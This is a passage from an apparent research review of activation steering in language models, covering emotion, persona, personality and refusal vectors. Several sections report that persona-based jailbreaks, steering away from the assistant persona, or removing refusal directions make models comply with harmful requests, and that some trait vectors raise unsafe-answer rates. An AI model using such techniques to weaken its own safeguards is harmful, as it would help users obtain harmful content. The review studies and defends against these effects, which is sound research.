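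Because of the rescaling, removing part of the shared component also strengthens the rest. The published cosines imply that "angry" has an alignment of about 0.895 with the shared direction, which gives it the following composition at each setting:

| Shared component kept | Amount of shared direction | Amount of remainder | Anger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.184 |
| Half | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.288 |
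| Quarter | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.119 |
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0.016 |

Anger was strongest when the vector contained equal amounts of the shared direction and the remainder. Anger rose as the remainder grew from 0.45 to 0.71, so the remainder probably contains something specific to anger. It then fell although the remainder kept growing, so the shared direction also seems necessary. These results fit the simple account of the two parts, but the four settings don't prove it because both amounts changed at once.

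Full removal may have failed because the remainder has no effect without the shared direction, or because the remainder is mostly noise after rescaling more than doubles its length. Noise is a serious possibility because the "angry" vector has low repeatability across speakers. Kuli describes the final score of 0.016 as below the unsteered rate, but the paper's table lists an anger score of 0.001 for unsteered speech, so a faint effect may have survived.

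"Surprise" became worse at the first step, and Kuli has no explanation for this. If the surprise vector's alignment with the shared direction is 0.94, the top of the reported range, only 12 per cent of its squared length lies outside that direction, compared with 20 per cent for "angry". Rescaling would then amplify a smaller and probably noisier remainder. Moshi preserved 77 per cent of the surprise score when real recordings passed through its output, so its ability to produce surprised speech is not the main obstacle.

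The model's activations also distinguish surprise from the other emotions. At layer 24, a linear classifier separated surprise from anger with 87.5 per cent accuracy and from happiness with 74.2 per cent, on speakers it had not seen. The weakness seems to come from the difference in means, which ignores how widely the recordings of each emotion vary. A direction that accounts for this variation might isolate surprise better.

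The change in the angry–happy cosine, from +0.69 to −0.56 after full removal, adds no separate evidence that the two emotions are opposites. If the original cosine is k and the two vectors have alignments a and b with the shared direction, the new cosine has to be

(k − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With k = 0.69 and both alignments at 0.895, this gives a cosine of −0.56. The cosine is negative because the shared direction contributes more overlap (ab = 0.80) than the two vectors originally had (k = 0.69).

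The choice of direction makes such a result likely. When the direction is the first singular vector, the remainders sum to zero if each is weighted by its vector's alignment with that direction. "Sad" has an alignment of only 0.245, so the remainders of "angry", "happy" and "surprise" must nearly cancel. With the other three alignments at 0.895, 0.895 and 0.94, the weighted average cosine for the three pairs is about −0.44. Most of the opposition between "angry" and "happy" therefore comes from this constraint, and only the difference between −0.44 and the pair's cosine of −0.56 is particular to them.

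All of the Moshi scores come from one automatic classifier, without a human listening test. The classifier tends to label silence as sadness, so Kuli scored only clips with at least 1.5 seconds of voiced sound.

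## Persona and personality vectors

Emotion vectors usually share a baseline, either neutral text or the average of all the emotions. Vectors for character traits mostly don't. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the standard recipe in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and it compares each trait with its own suppression. Feng and colleagues, who used it for their ten personality poles, describe the steps:

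1. A language model receives a description of the trait and writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other suppresses it. The model also writes 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring guide.
2. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, while the experimenter records its residual stream. The other half are for testing the vector.
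3. The experimenter subtracts the average activation in the trait-suppressing answers from the average in the trait-expressing ones.

The baseline for each trait is its opposite. Chen and colleagues studied undesirable traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), so their vectors may all contain the "undesirable rather than desirable" component that such baselines can leave behind. High cosine similarities among these vectors would therefore not show that the model represents evil and sycophancy as related. A fairer test would add traits that are neither good nor bad, such as formality, and check whether the overlap extends to them.

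### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used one baseline for all their personas. They prompted three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle. Five system prompts and 240 questions produced 1,200 responses per role. A second language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. They averaged the activations for full and partial performances separately, so one role could supply two vectors, and dropped any group with fewer than ten responses. This left 377 to 463 vectors per model. For the ordinary assistant, they averaged activations over another 1,200 responses to the same questions, with no assigned role.

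They subtracted the mean over roles and applied PCA to the residuals. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70 per cent of the variance between roles, whereas an equal number of unrelated vectors would need more than 260 components. Most of the differences between roles therefore lie in a low-dimensional space. That space covers only part of what a model represents, accounting for 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance in activations across 18,777 ordinary chat responses.

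To compare components between models, Lu and colleagues took the cosine of every role with a component and correlated these lists across models.

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | near zero |

The first component runs from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to consultants and reviewers. The ordinary assistant is 3 per cent of the way in from the consultants' end of the range. On the next nine components, it is between 27 and 50 per cent of the way in from the edge. The later components are harder to name. In Qwen and Llama, the second seems to separate collective beings, such as a swarm or a hive, from individuals, while in Gemma it separates informal roles from systematic ones.

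The base version of Gemma, which has had no instruction training, gave nearly identical components when it was run on responses that the instruction-trained version had written. This shows that both versions represent the differences between these texts similarly, but it is weaker evidence of which characters the base model would play unprompted.

For steering, Lu and colleagues used a simpler vector, the Assistant Axis:

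axis = average for the assistant − average over fully played roles

The axis is the role family's common part with its sign reversed. Its cosine with the first principal component was above 0.60 at every layer. At the middle layer it was above 0.71, so at least half of the axis's squared length lies along that component. The rest may include whatever all role-played answers have in common, such as obeying an instruction to be someone else, which PCA misses because centring removes it.

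The two vectors worked about equally well in the interventions. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of averages to anyone repeating the work, because the first component in another model may not separate the assistant from other characters.

### What steering along the axis changes

One experiment used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, the models usually played these roles while still calling themselves an AI. Steering away from the assistant made them more likely to stop identifying as an AI. Qwen, told to be a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. With stronger steering, it described praying to "the god of the code".

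At moderate strength, this fits the simple account from the steering section, with the system prompt in place of a residual. The prompt chooses the role, and the axis determines how fully the model adopts it. At high strength, the axis also adds a style of its own, and Llama and Gemma both drifted into mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role. The models differed even at lower strengths. Qwen mostly invented human lives for itself, Gemma mostly took on non-human identities, and Llama did both about equally. The average over hundreds of roles is evidently not a neutral state of being in character.

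Steering the other way, towards the assistant, significantly reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona willing to help with harmful requests. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded in 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of cases, while the same questions without a persona drew harmful answers in 0.5 to 4.5 per cent. The reduction came mostly from the models redirecting their answers to something harmless rather than refusing.

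Constant steering also pushes on responses that need no correction, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which acts only when the activation strays too far:

h → h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, with length 1, and τ is a minimum value. If the projection h·v is below τ, the formula raises it to τ; otherwise it changes nothing. The best settings were 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ at the 25th percentile of projections in the role-playing data, which is close to the assistant's average. These settings reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent, with almost no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

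Models also moved along the axis without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the assistant when helping with code or writing but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI self-awareness. The content of the latest user message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position along the axis, but only 10 per cent of the change since the previous response.

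Position on the axis does not determine which character the model becomes. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role for one turn and then made a harmful request. The further the first turn lay from the assistant, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. Something outside the axis must explain the difference, and the obvious candidate is the demon's residual. These experiments can't confirm that, because they vary the common direction and leave the rest of each role to the prompt. A direct test would add the residuals for "angel" and "demon" at a fixed position on the axis, with no role in the prompt.

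### Do the Big Five traits overlap?

The Big Five personality traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, built a vector for each from BIG5-CHAT, a collection of dialogue with labels for high and low levels of a trait. They subtracted the average last-token activation on the low examples from the average on the high ones, and combined the results across layers. The traits overlapped considerably:

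| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.37 | −0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | | 0.04 | 0.33 | −0.41 |
| Extraversion | | | 0.25 | −0.46 |
| Agreeableness | | | | −0.55 |

Whether this family has a common part depends on which way the "neuroticism" vector points. If we rescale all five vectors to the same length, their mean accounts for 21 per cent of the total squared length, about what five unrelated vectors would give. Reversing "neuroticism" to point towards emotional stability makes every cosine in the table positive and raises the mean's share to 51 per cent. Most people would call all five traits in the reversed family desirable, so the common part may be a generally favourable tone, which an experimenter who kept the usual labels would miss.

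Bhandari and colleagues conclude that personality lies in a low-dimensional shared space, because three principal components explained more than 90 per cent of the variance among the five vectors. That figure should be compared with the 60 per cent that three components would explain for five unrelated vectors of equal length, or 75 per cent after centring.

They also tried making all the trait vectors orthogonal. This removed the overlap, but they report a substantial drop in steering, without giving scores. They settled on separating only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They say some traits rely on shared content, and that removing it pushes the vectors away from the activations the model normally produces.

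The drop probably occurred because the removed part contributed to the steering, as it seems to have done for the "interpretations" vector in the empathy study. The cosines make a loss of length an unlikely explanation. By the inverse-matrix formula, residualising each trait on the other four would leave "openness" with 65 per cent of its length, "extraversion" with 67, "neuroticism" with 72, "agreeableness" with 81 and "conscientiousness" with 83, so none of the residuals would need much rescaling.

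### A study that found nearly orthogonal traits

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, reached a different result. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano, and explain every answer. The answers gave each character a score on all five traits. The explanations then served as persona descriptions while the model answered ten general questions, and Frising and Balcells recorded its activations. For each trait they fitted

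score = w·a + b

where a is the average activation over characters with the same score, and used the weights w as the trait's direction. Directions for different traits had little overlap. They also separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of a trait, which the fitting had not used.

However, a mean difference describes how activations change with a trait, whereas w is used to predict the trait from the activations, and a good predictor cancels out the effects of other traits. Two traits can therefore have similar mean differences but opposing weights. Suppose that extraversion moves activations along (1, 0), openness moves them along (0.6, 0.8), and the two traits vary independently. The mean differences lie along these directions and have a cosine of 0.6. The weights that predict extraversion perfectly are (1, −0.75), and those for openness are (0, 1.25). Their cosine is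 −0.6.

The regression also had only between a few dozen and a few hundred averages in a space of 8,192 dimensions, because ten items scored from 1 to 5 allow only 41 different totals per trait. Many different weight vectors fit such data perfectly, and the one the software returns will partly fit noise. This makes directions for different traits look closer to orthogonal than they are.

Frising and Balcells compared their regression directions with the directions of greatest variance, found by singular value decomposition. The directions of greatest variance were nearly orthogonal to the regression directions at the last prompt token and tended to be similar for all five traits, so they suggest that these directions contain no information about how strongly a trait is expressed. Some of the similarity was inevitable, because the same characters answered the same questions for every trait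 and the decomposition uses the scores only to group the characters. The result is still a reason to check the largest component against the labels before treating it as a personality vector.

Steering with the regression directions worked in a narrow setting, where the model had to choose five of ten statements about itself. Adding the extraversion direction shifted its choices from "I don't talk a lot" towards "I make friends easily". Steering had limited influence on open-ended text, and other information in the prompt could easily override it. This may be due less to the directions than to where they were added, because Frising and Balcells added them only at the last token of the prompt, not at every generated token.

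### "Approximately orthogonal" vectors in PERSONA

Feng and colleagues describe their ten vectors as approximately orthogonal, but several pairs from different dimensions have cosines far from zero. The cosine is 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", 0.60 between "nervous" and "careless", and −0.71 between "calm" and "careless". They attribute these values to associations in the training text, such as the stereotype that calm people are reliable.

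Their case for independence rests mainly on behaviour. They steered Qwen2.5 7B with the "nervous" vector and scored the answers from 0 to 100 for both nervousness and carelessness:

| Trait scored | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 10.5 | 18.2 |

Carelessness rose 18 per cent as much as nervousness at strength 2 and 24 per cent as much at strength 1, so the side effect is relatively larger at the lower strength. Both figures are well below what a cosine of 0.60 might suggest. Carelessness seems to respond only when the steering is strong enough, since its own vector raised the carelessness score from 2.8 to 83.8 at strength 1.

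A similar test of "calm" and "dependable", which overlap heavily, would reveal little because the unsteered model already scores 96.1 for calmness and 93.5 for dependability, so neither score could rise much. The same problem weakens another test, in which Feng and colleagues held "outgoing" at strength 1 and varied "compassionate". Extraversion changed by no more than 1.2 points, but agreeableness started at 91 and also had little room to rise.

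Similar vectors can also have opposite side effects. The unsteered model complied with 25.3 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard safety test. The "careless" vector raised this rate by 3.8 percentage points, while the "nervous" vector, which has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with "careless", lowered it by 4.2. These changes are small and come without error ranges, but they conflict with the assumption that similar vectors have similar side effects.

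### How far the methods explain the conflict

A fourth set of vectors helps separate the possible causes. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) trained logistic-regression classifiers on BIG5-CHAT and used the classifiers' weights as steering vectors.

| Study | Comparison for each trait | Text | Calculation | Overlap |
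|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | High and low examples | BIG5-CHAT | Mean difference | −0.55 to 0.68 |
| Hoppe and colleagues | High and low examples | BIG5-CHAT | Classifier | Marked, for example between extraversion and openness |
| Feng and colleagues | Prompts for and against one pole | The model's own answers | Mean difference | Several pairs beyond ±0.6 |
| Frising and Balcells | Scores from low to high | Answers in character | Linear regression | Low |

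Three of the four studies found substantial overlap, and much of the disagreement with *PERSONA* is over what counts as approximately orthogonal. Frising and Balcells did not find substantial overlap, but their use of regression can't fully explain why. Classifiers also learn to predict labels, yet those trained on BIG5-CHAT still overlapped.

The data probably matter as well. A classifier for extraversion is trained on texts labeled high or low in extraversion. If the extraverted texts also sound more open, openness helps to classify them, and nothing in training penalizes its use. The fictional characters combine traits in many ways, and some are quiet but imaginative or sociable but conventional, so a regression for extraversion does better if it ignores openness.

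Individual cosines vary with the data too. Neuroticism opposes conscientiousness in BIG5-CHAT, which matches the overlap between "nervous" and "careless" in *PERSONA*. But extraversion and conscientiousness are almost unrelated in BIG5-CHAT, while "outgoing" and "careless" strongly overlap in *PERSONA*. Finding out how much of this comes from the model would require applying both calculations to the same texts, with examples for each trait matched on the other four.

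More recent evidence also favours dependence. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Bhandari and others, which found that the Big Five steering directions are geometrically dependent and that making directions independent does not guarantee independent effects on behaviour.

### Training each vector after the last

Projection removes the overlap between finished vectors. Hoppe and colleagues instead account for it during training, with a method they call sequential adaptive steering:

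1. Train a classifier for one trait on ordinary activations, and use its weights as the first steering vector.
2. Add this vector to the model at random strengths and record the activations at a later layer.
3. Train the classifier for the next trait on a mixture of these shifted activations and ordinary ones.
4. Repeat for the remaining traits, with all the earlier vectors active at random strengths.

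The random shifts tend to make the vectors orthogonal because they carry no information about the new trait. If extraversion comes first, an activation's position along the extraversion direction depends partly on chance, so the openness classifier learns to rely on other directions. The shift passes through several layers before it reaches the classifier, so the classifier also adapts to how those layers change it. Projecting one original vector out of another would not account for those changes.

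The procedure does not produce a separate common part, and its results depend on the order in which the traits are trained. The first trait keeps everything it shares with the others, while each later trait loses whatever it shares with earlier ones.

Hoppe and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B with a demanding combination of high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. Trait scores run from 1 to 5.

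| | No steering | Vectors trained separately | Vectors trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion (target: high) | 3.50 | 3.62 | 4.20 |
| Neuroticism (target: high) | 2.88 | 3.10 | 4.10 |
| Agreeableness (target: low) | 4.00 | 3.61 | 2.62 |
| Perplexity | 9.95 | 27.16 | 14.54 |

The separately trained vectors nearly tripled perplexity but barely changed the traits. Cancellation between the vectors can't fully explain the weak effects. Bhandari's cosine similarities, from the same dataset and model, imply that the high-neuroticism and low-agreeableness vectors would weaken the effect on extraversion but reinforce each other. All three effects were weak, which supports Hoppe and colleagues' explanation that the early vectors shift the activations into a region where the later ones no longer work.

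The comparison includes no vectors with the overlap projected out, so it doesn't show that sequential training is better than subtraction. It also covers only one combination of traits, with answers of at most 20 tokens. Even the sequential vectors raised perplexity by 46 per cent.

These results are compatible with the loss that Bhandari and colleagues saw after orthogonalisation. They steered one trait at a time, and in that setting the shared part can only help the target trait or have no effect on it. When several vectors are added at once, it can be worth accepting some loss in each trait to avoid adding the shared part repeatedly.

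### Which traits combine

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built persona vectors for 53 traits and tested all 171 pairs from a subset of 19, which included the Big Five, sycophancy, hallucination and sarcasm. For each pair, they added both vectors to Qwen3 8B at the same layer, each at the highest strength they had used for that vector alone, and compared the trait scores with those from steering each trait separately.

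Three of the 19 traits had already been labelled "natural", meaning that the model scored at least 70 out of 100 on them without steering and gained little from it. The other 16 were "steerable", meaning that the model scored low on them without steering but responded to it. A combination counted as constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points, dominant if one trait survived at the other's expense, and destructive if both lost more than 20 points.

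| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Every destructive pair consisted of two steerable traits, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits act as anchors. That may be right, but the result follows partly from how the traits are defined. The model expresses a natural trait without steering, so the trait's score doesn't depend on its vector still working when combined with another. The 51 pairs with a natural trait are also not independent evidence, because they all involve the same three natural traits.

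The results also do not show that overlap causes the failures. Adding two vectors at full strength usually changes the activations more than adding one, and too large a change can degrade the text and lower both scores, whatever the vectors' directions. The study has no control with random vectors of matched norm to rule this out. Pairing each trait vector with a random vector of the same norm, and plotting the score losses for real pairs against their cosines, would show how much of the interference is specific to the traits.

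### Vectors for two traits at once

All these methods start from single traits and then combine them. Zai and colleagues did the reverse, using eight "cognitive functions" from Jungian psychology, which describe ways of attending to information and making judgements. A brainstorming assistant might need extraverted intuition to explore possibilities and introverted thinking to check their logic.

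They collected self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters and had language models answer a questionnaire as each one. The vector for a single function was the average activation for the ten highest-scoring characters minus the average for the ten lowest. For a joint target, they ranked the characters by the sum of two scores and repeated the calculation, which gave a vector u₁₂ without reference to the single vectors u₁ and u₂. They then looked for the weights that brought

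w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

as close as possible to u₁₂.

For twelve joint targets in three open models, the matching pair of single vectors gave a better approximation than unrelated pairs. But a substantial residual remained, which Zai and colleagues interpret as structure that the single vectors don't capture.

The residual may also come from noise, because each vector depends on only 20 characters and the joint vector uses a partly different 20. Even if the two functions added inside the model, the quirks of the selected characters would leave a residual. Recomputing the joint vector from the next ten characters at each end would show how much of the residual is repeatable. Comparing steering with the sum to steering with the joint vector would show whether the residual matters for steering, a question that Zai and colleagues leave open.

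### Do a persona and a task simply add?

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, asked a similar question about prompts such as "As Warren Buffett, recommend a book". The method uses four prompts: a bland persona with a bland task (BB), the chosen persona with the bland task (XB), the bland persona with the chosen task (BY), and both choices together (XY). If h is the activation for each prompt at one layer and token, then

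persona effect: Δ_X = h_XB − h_BB
task effect: Δ_Y = h_BY − h_BB
combined effect: Δ_XY = h_XY − h_BB
interaction = Δ_XY − Δ_X − Δ_Y

An interaction of zero would mean the two parts add perfectly. Xu tested 8 detailed personas, such as a doctor and a chef, with 6 tasks. At layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, at the last token of the prompt, the combined effect had a median cosine of 0.82 with the sum of the separate effects. That is high, but it means the interaction in a typical case was at least 57 per cent as long as the combined effect.

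Xu tested whether the interaction mattered by replacing the real activation with the sum h_BB + Δ_X + Δ_Y. The change in the model's predictions for the next ten tokens was measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The median divergence was 0.07 at layer 10, 0.23 at layer 14 and 0.52 at layer 18. It was lower at the first two tokens of the answer. Xu concludes that persona and task are close to additive in the early and middle layers, around the point where the answer begins.

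A low value could also mean that this one activation has little influence on the answer. Another of Xu's experiments suggests this explanation. It checked whether 80-token answers contained words typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for an engineer.

| Condition | Answers with a typical word |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, no change | 16 of 24 |
| Activation replaced by the sum | 14 of 24 |
| Persona effect subtracted from the activation | 15 of 24 |
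| Persona deleted from the prompt | 1 of 24 |

Replacing the activation with the sum did little harm, but removing the persona effect entirely also did little harm. This test therefore can't show whether the parts add.

Xu also tried to install a persona by inserting the sum into a prompt that didn't mention the persona. The median divergence from the real persona's output fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Inserting the exact activation from the full prompt, including the interaction, reduced it only to 2.64, so additivity doesn't explain most of the failure. As the model writes, it keeps attending to the words that describe the persona, and a change at one token can't replace them. Repeating the insertion at up to nine layers didn't help. Adding persona vectors at every token of the answer avoids at least part of this problem.

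## Refusal and misalignment vectors

Refusal was an early case in which one direction appeared to control a whole behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) identified a direction that strongly influences whether a chat model declines a harmful request. But models also decline harmless requests, for example because they lack the information or can't do what the user asks. If each kind of refusal has its own vector, the single direction may be close to the common part of those vectors.

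### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. Some kinds involved safety and content policy, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others involved requests beyond the model's abilities, requests that treat it as a person, and questions too incomplete to answer. One covered harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Each direction was the average activation on 32 prompts of one kind minus the average on 32 prompts that the model should answer.

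In Gemma 2 9B, typical cosines between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, but several pairs were nearly orthogonal. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and policy and the other for missing abilities or information. If the average cosine were 0.5, the mean would account for about 55 per cent of the directions' total squared length, compared with 9 per cent for 11 unrelated vectors.

Part of this overlap could be noise, because 10 of the 11 directions drew their answerable prompts from one pool. If they all used the same 32 prompts, sampling error alone could give an expected cosine as high as 0.5. But that error would raise all the cosines by similar amounts, so it can't explain why they fall into groups.

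Joad and colleagues then steered the model with each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. The table gives refusal rates at the main strength tested and shows the direction for incomplete questions separately.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, ten directions | Harmless prompts refused, ten directions | "Incomplete" direction (harmful, harmless) |
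|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96–100% | 93–100% | 92%, 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88–100% | 85–100% | 65%, 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 93–97% | 90–100% | 50%, 47% |

None of the directions made the models much better at choosing which prompts to refuse. The rates in the table show little else, because almost any two directions look alike once the model refuses nearly everything. At lower strengths, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also rose together, though more gradually for the directions unrelated to safety. The "incomplete" direction was an exception in Qwen, where it had almost no effect on either rate. It tends to produce short expressions of confusion, which the automatic classifier may not count as refusals.

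A common part would explain why such different directions have similar effects. In a family of 11 directions with an average pairwise cosine of 0.5, a typical member has a cosine of about 0.74 with the mean, so steering strongly with any member adds a lot of c. Steering with the mean and with each residual separately would test this explanation.

The directions differed more in how they made the models refuse. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person led to refusals emphasizing that the model isn't human. The directions for unsupported requests led to responses that the task was impossible, and several of the safety directions led to moral judgements or warnings about harm.

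Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the source of these styles. For each kind of refusal, they ranked features by how much more often the features were active on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered. A small set of features ranked highly for all 11 kinds. A larger set ranked highly for only one or a few kinds and matched particular styles, such as legal disclaimers. Steering with the top ten features for each kind gave about the same trade-off as steering with the original directions, and random features had much weaker effects.

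It is less clear what the core features represent. A language model labelled some of them as harm-related in one dataset and as capability-related in another. After the safety direction was removed, models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests in the non-safety categories, so that direction alone doesn't account for every refusal.

### Changing the style of a refusal

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tested style more directly in Gemma 2 9B. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", both of which it usually refuses. They found a direction for each kind of prompt by contrasting it with ordinary factual questions, then identified the sparse features most associated with that direction.

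Raising the features for harmful requests to their usual level on such requests made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless prompts. Raising the features for questions about the model itself led to 7 refusals on the same prompts, and random features led to none in 150 trials. The wording of the refusals reflected which features were raised. When asked about learning Spanish, the model warned that learning a language is "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor" with the harmful-request features raised. With the features for questions about itself raised, it said that as a language model it couldn't personally learn or experience things.

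These rates are low, but the difference from the random features is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is also consistent with Joad and colleagues' claim that the specific part of a refusal vector affects wording, but it doesn't isolate that part, because each feature set could include features common to both kinds of refusal.

Khindkar and Povarova also ran an experiment in which the decision to refuse stayed nearly constant. They added the harmful-request direction while the model responded to questions about itself, most of which it continued to refuse. The frequency of expressions such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 when they added random directions. In the reverse test, they added the direction for questions about the model itself to harmful requests, and the frequency of expressions such as "as an AI" rose from 0.21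 to 2.75.

The increases were 7.8 and 2.5 expressions per 100 tokens, a ratio of about three, although Khindkar and Povarova describe the second effect as an order of magnitude smaller. The second effect was also the larger one relative to its starting rate. Because the two word lists differ in length as well, these counts are weak evidence that one direction influences style more than the other.

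The cosine between the two directions was 0.25, which is little evidence for or against a common part. Both directions were computed from ten prompts per category, with the same ten ordinary questions as the baseline, so noise in that small baseline could produce an overlap of this size.

### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

Separate, closely matched baselines provide better evidence of a common part. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as details of a fictional person, and another asks for something it shouldn't provide, such as private details of a real person. The other two are controls, each made by editing one of these prompts as little as possible so that the model should answer it.

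Subtracting the activations for each control prompt from those for its refusal prompt gave one vector for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they matched best, in three models each tested with and without extra refusal training. Son and colleagues also report that the common part has 0.92 to 0.95 of each vector's length and the residual 0.32 to 0.39, but these figures follow directly from the cosine.

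The common part accounts for 85 to 90 per cent of the squared length under the rule for two vectors of equal length, compared with 50 per cent for two unrelated vectors. Errors in a shared baseline can't explain this overlap, because each vector has its own controls. The common part may still include whatever the two kinds of edit share, since both replace a problematic target with an ordinary one.

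A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls also recognised knowledge refusals, with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared process first commits the model to refusing, and that features in later layers specify the reason.

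The asymmetry may have a simpler cause. Classifiers separated knowledge refusals from their controls with about 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 to 86 per cent for safety refusals. A classifier could reach the higher accuracy by recognising invented names, which would not help with safety refusals. If so, the asymmetry reflects the prompts as much as the order in which the model makes its decision.

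### How many directions does refusal need?

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions an experimenter needs to reliably induce and suppress refusal. They define the steering dimensionality as the number of directions beyond which adding another brings little improvement. For refusals caused by safety training, one direction was enough in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Several distinct directions worked about equally well, as we would expect if each contains enough of the same common part.

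In general refusal, the model declined because it had been instructed to refuse everything, including a harmless question about nuclear fusion. Even five directions did not control this behavior reliably, and the directions for safety refusal did not fully cover it.

The two cases also differ in where the activations came from. The safety directions came from the ends of harmful and harmless prompts, before any answer, while the general directions came from the ends of completed answers, which Ye and colleagues found to be a much weaker source of steering vectors. Five directions may have failed for general refusal either because it is more complex or because the method captured it poorly. Building general directions from the end of an instruction to refuse would distinguish these explanations.

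### A component that weakens safety

Steering can affect refusal even when its target has nothing to do with safety. All six emotion vectors that Sun and colleagues tested made refusal more likely, but other vectors weaken it. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), the source of the sycophancy result in the steering section, studied how vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness affect refusal. It measured how often harmful requests led to unsafe answers, averaged over seven test conditions.

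For each vector, they searched for a single direction whose removal would make the model refuse harmful requests again. Removing it also had to preserve the vector's intended effect and not make the model refuse more harmless requests.

| Model | No steering | Original vectors | Standard refusal direction removed from the vectors | Fitted component removed from the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
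| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction from the steering vectors lowered the rate of unsafe answers only slightly, so overlap with that direction explains only part of the increase. Removing the fitted component brought the rate close to the unsteered level or below it. The corrected vectors kept an average of 88 to 113 per cent of their intended effect, depending on the model. Even a vector for shorter answers raised the rate of unsafe answers by 8.0 points in Qwen2.5 7B, and removing its fitted component reversed the increase.

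Li and Kasneci fitted a separate component to each of three behaviours, and the components had pairwise cosines of 0.24 to 0.84. Corrigibility and self-awareness were the most alike, while power-seeking tended to differ from both. In the earlier test, Li and Kasneci removed the average of the three components, which is their common part, from the sycophancy vector. This eliminated a little over half of the rise in unsafe answers, whereas removing a component fitted to the sycophancy vector itself brought the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

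The rest of the added risk need not come from a component specific to sycophancy. The fitted version reduced risk below the unsteered level, so it did more than cancel the damage. Projecting one direction out of a vector also changes how the vector aligns with every direction that overlaps the removed one, so the search could have found a correction that points the vector towards refusal. Trying a component fitted to another concept, such as corrigibility, would show how much of the advantage comes from fitting the component to the right vector.

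The sycophancy test is weak evidence that the correction preserves the intended effect, because the original vector raised the sycophancy score by only 0.047 on a ten-point scale. The three main behaviours provide stronger evidence.

Subtracting a vector instead of adding it should reverse the effect of a fixed component. This was largely true in the two Qwen models, where adding the vectors produced more unsafe answers and subtracting them mostly produced fewer. In Llama, strong steering in either direction increased unsafe answers under several test conditions. Some of that increase must be nonlinear, perhaps because any large change disrupts refusal. Removing the fitted component still made the increase smaller in both directions.

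### Evidence for one misalignment direction

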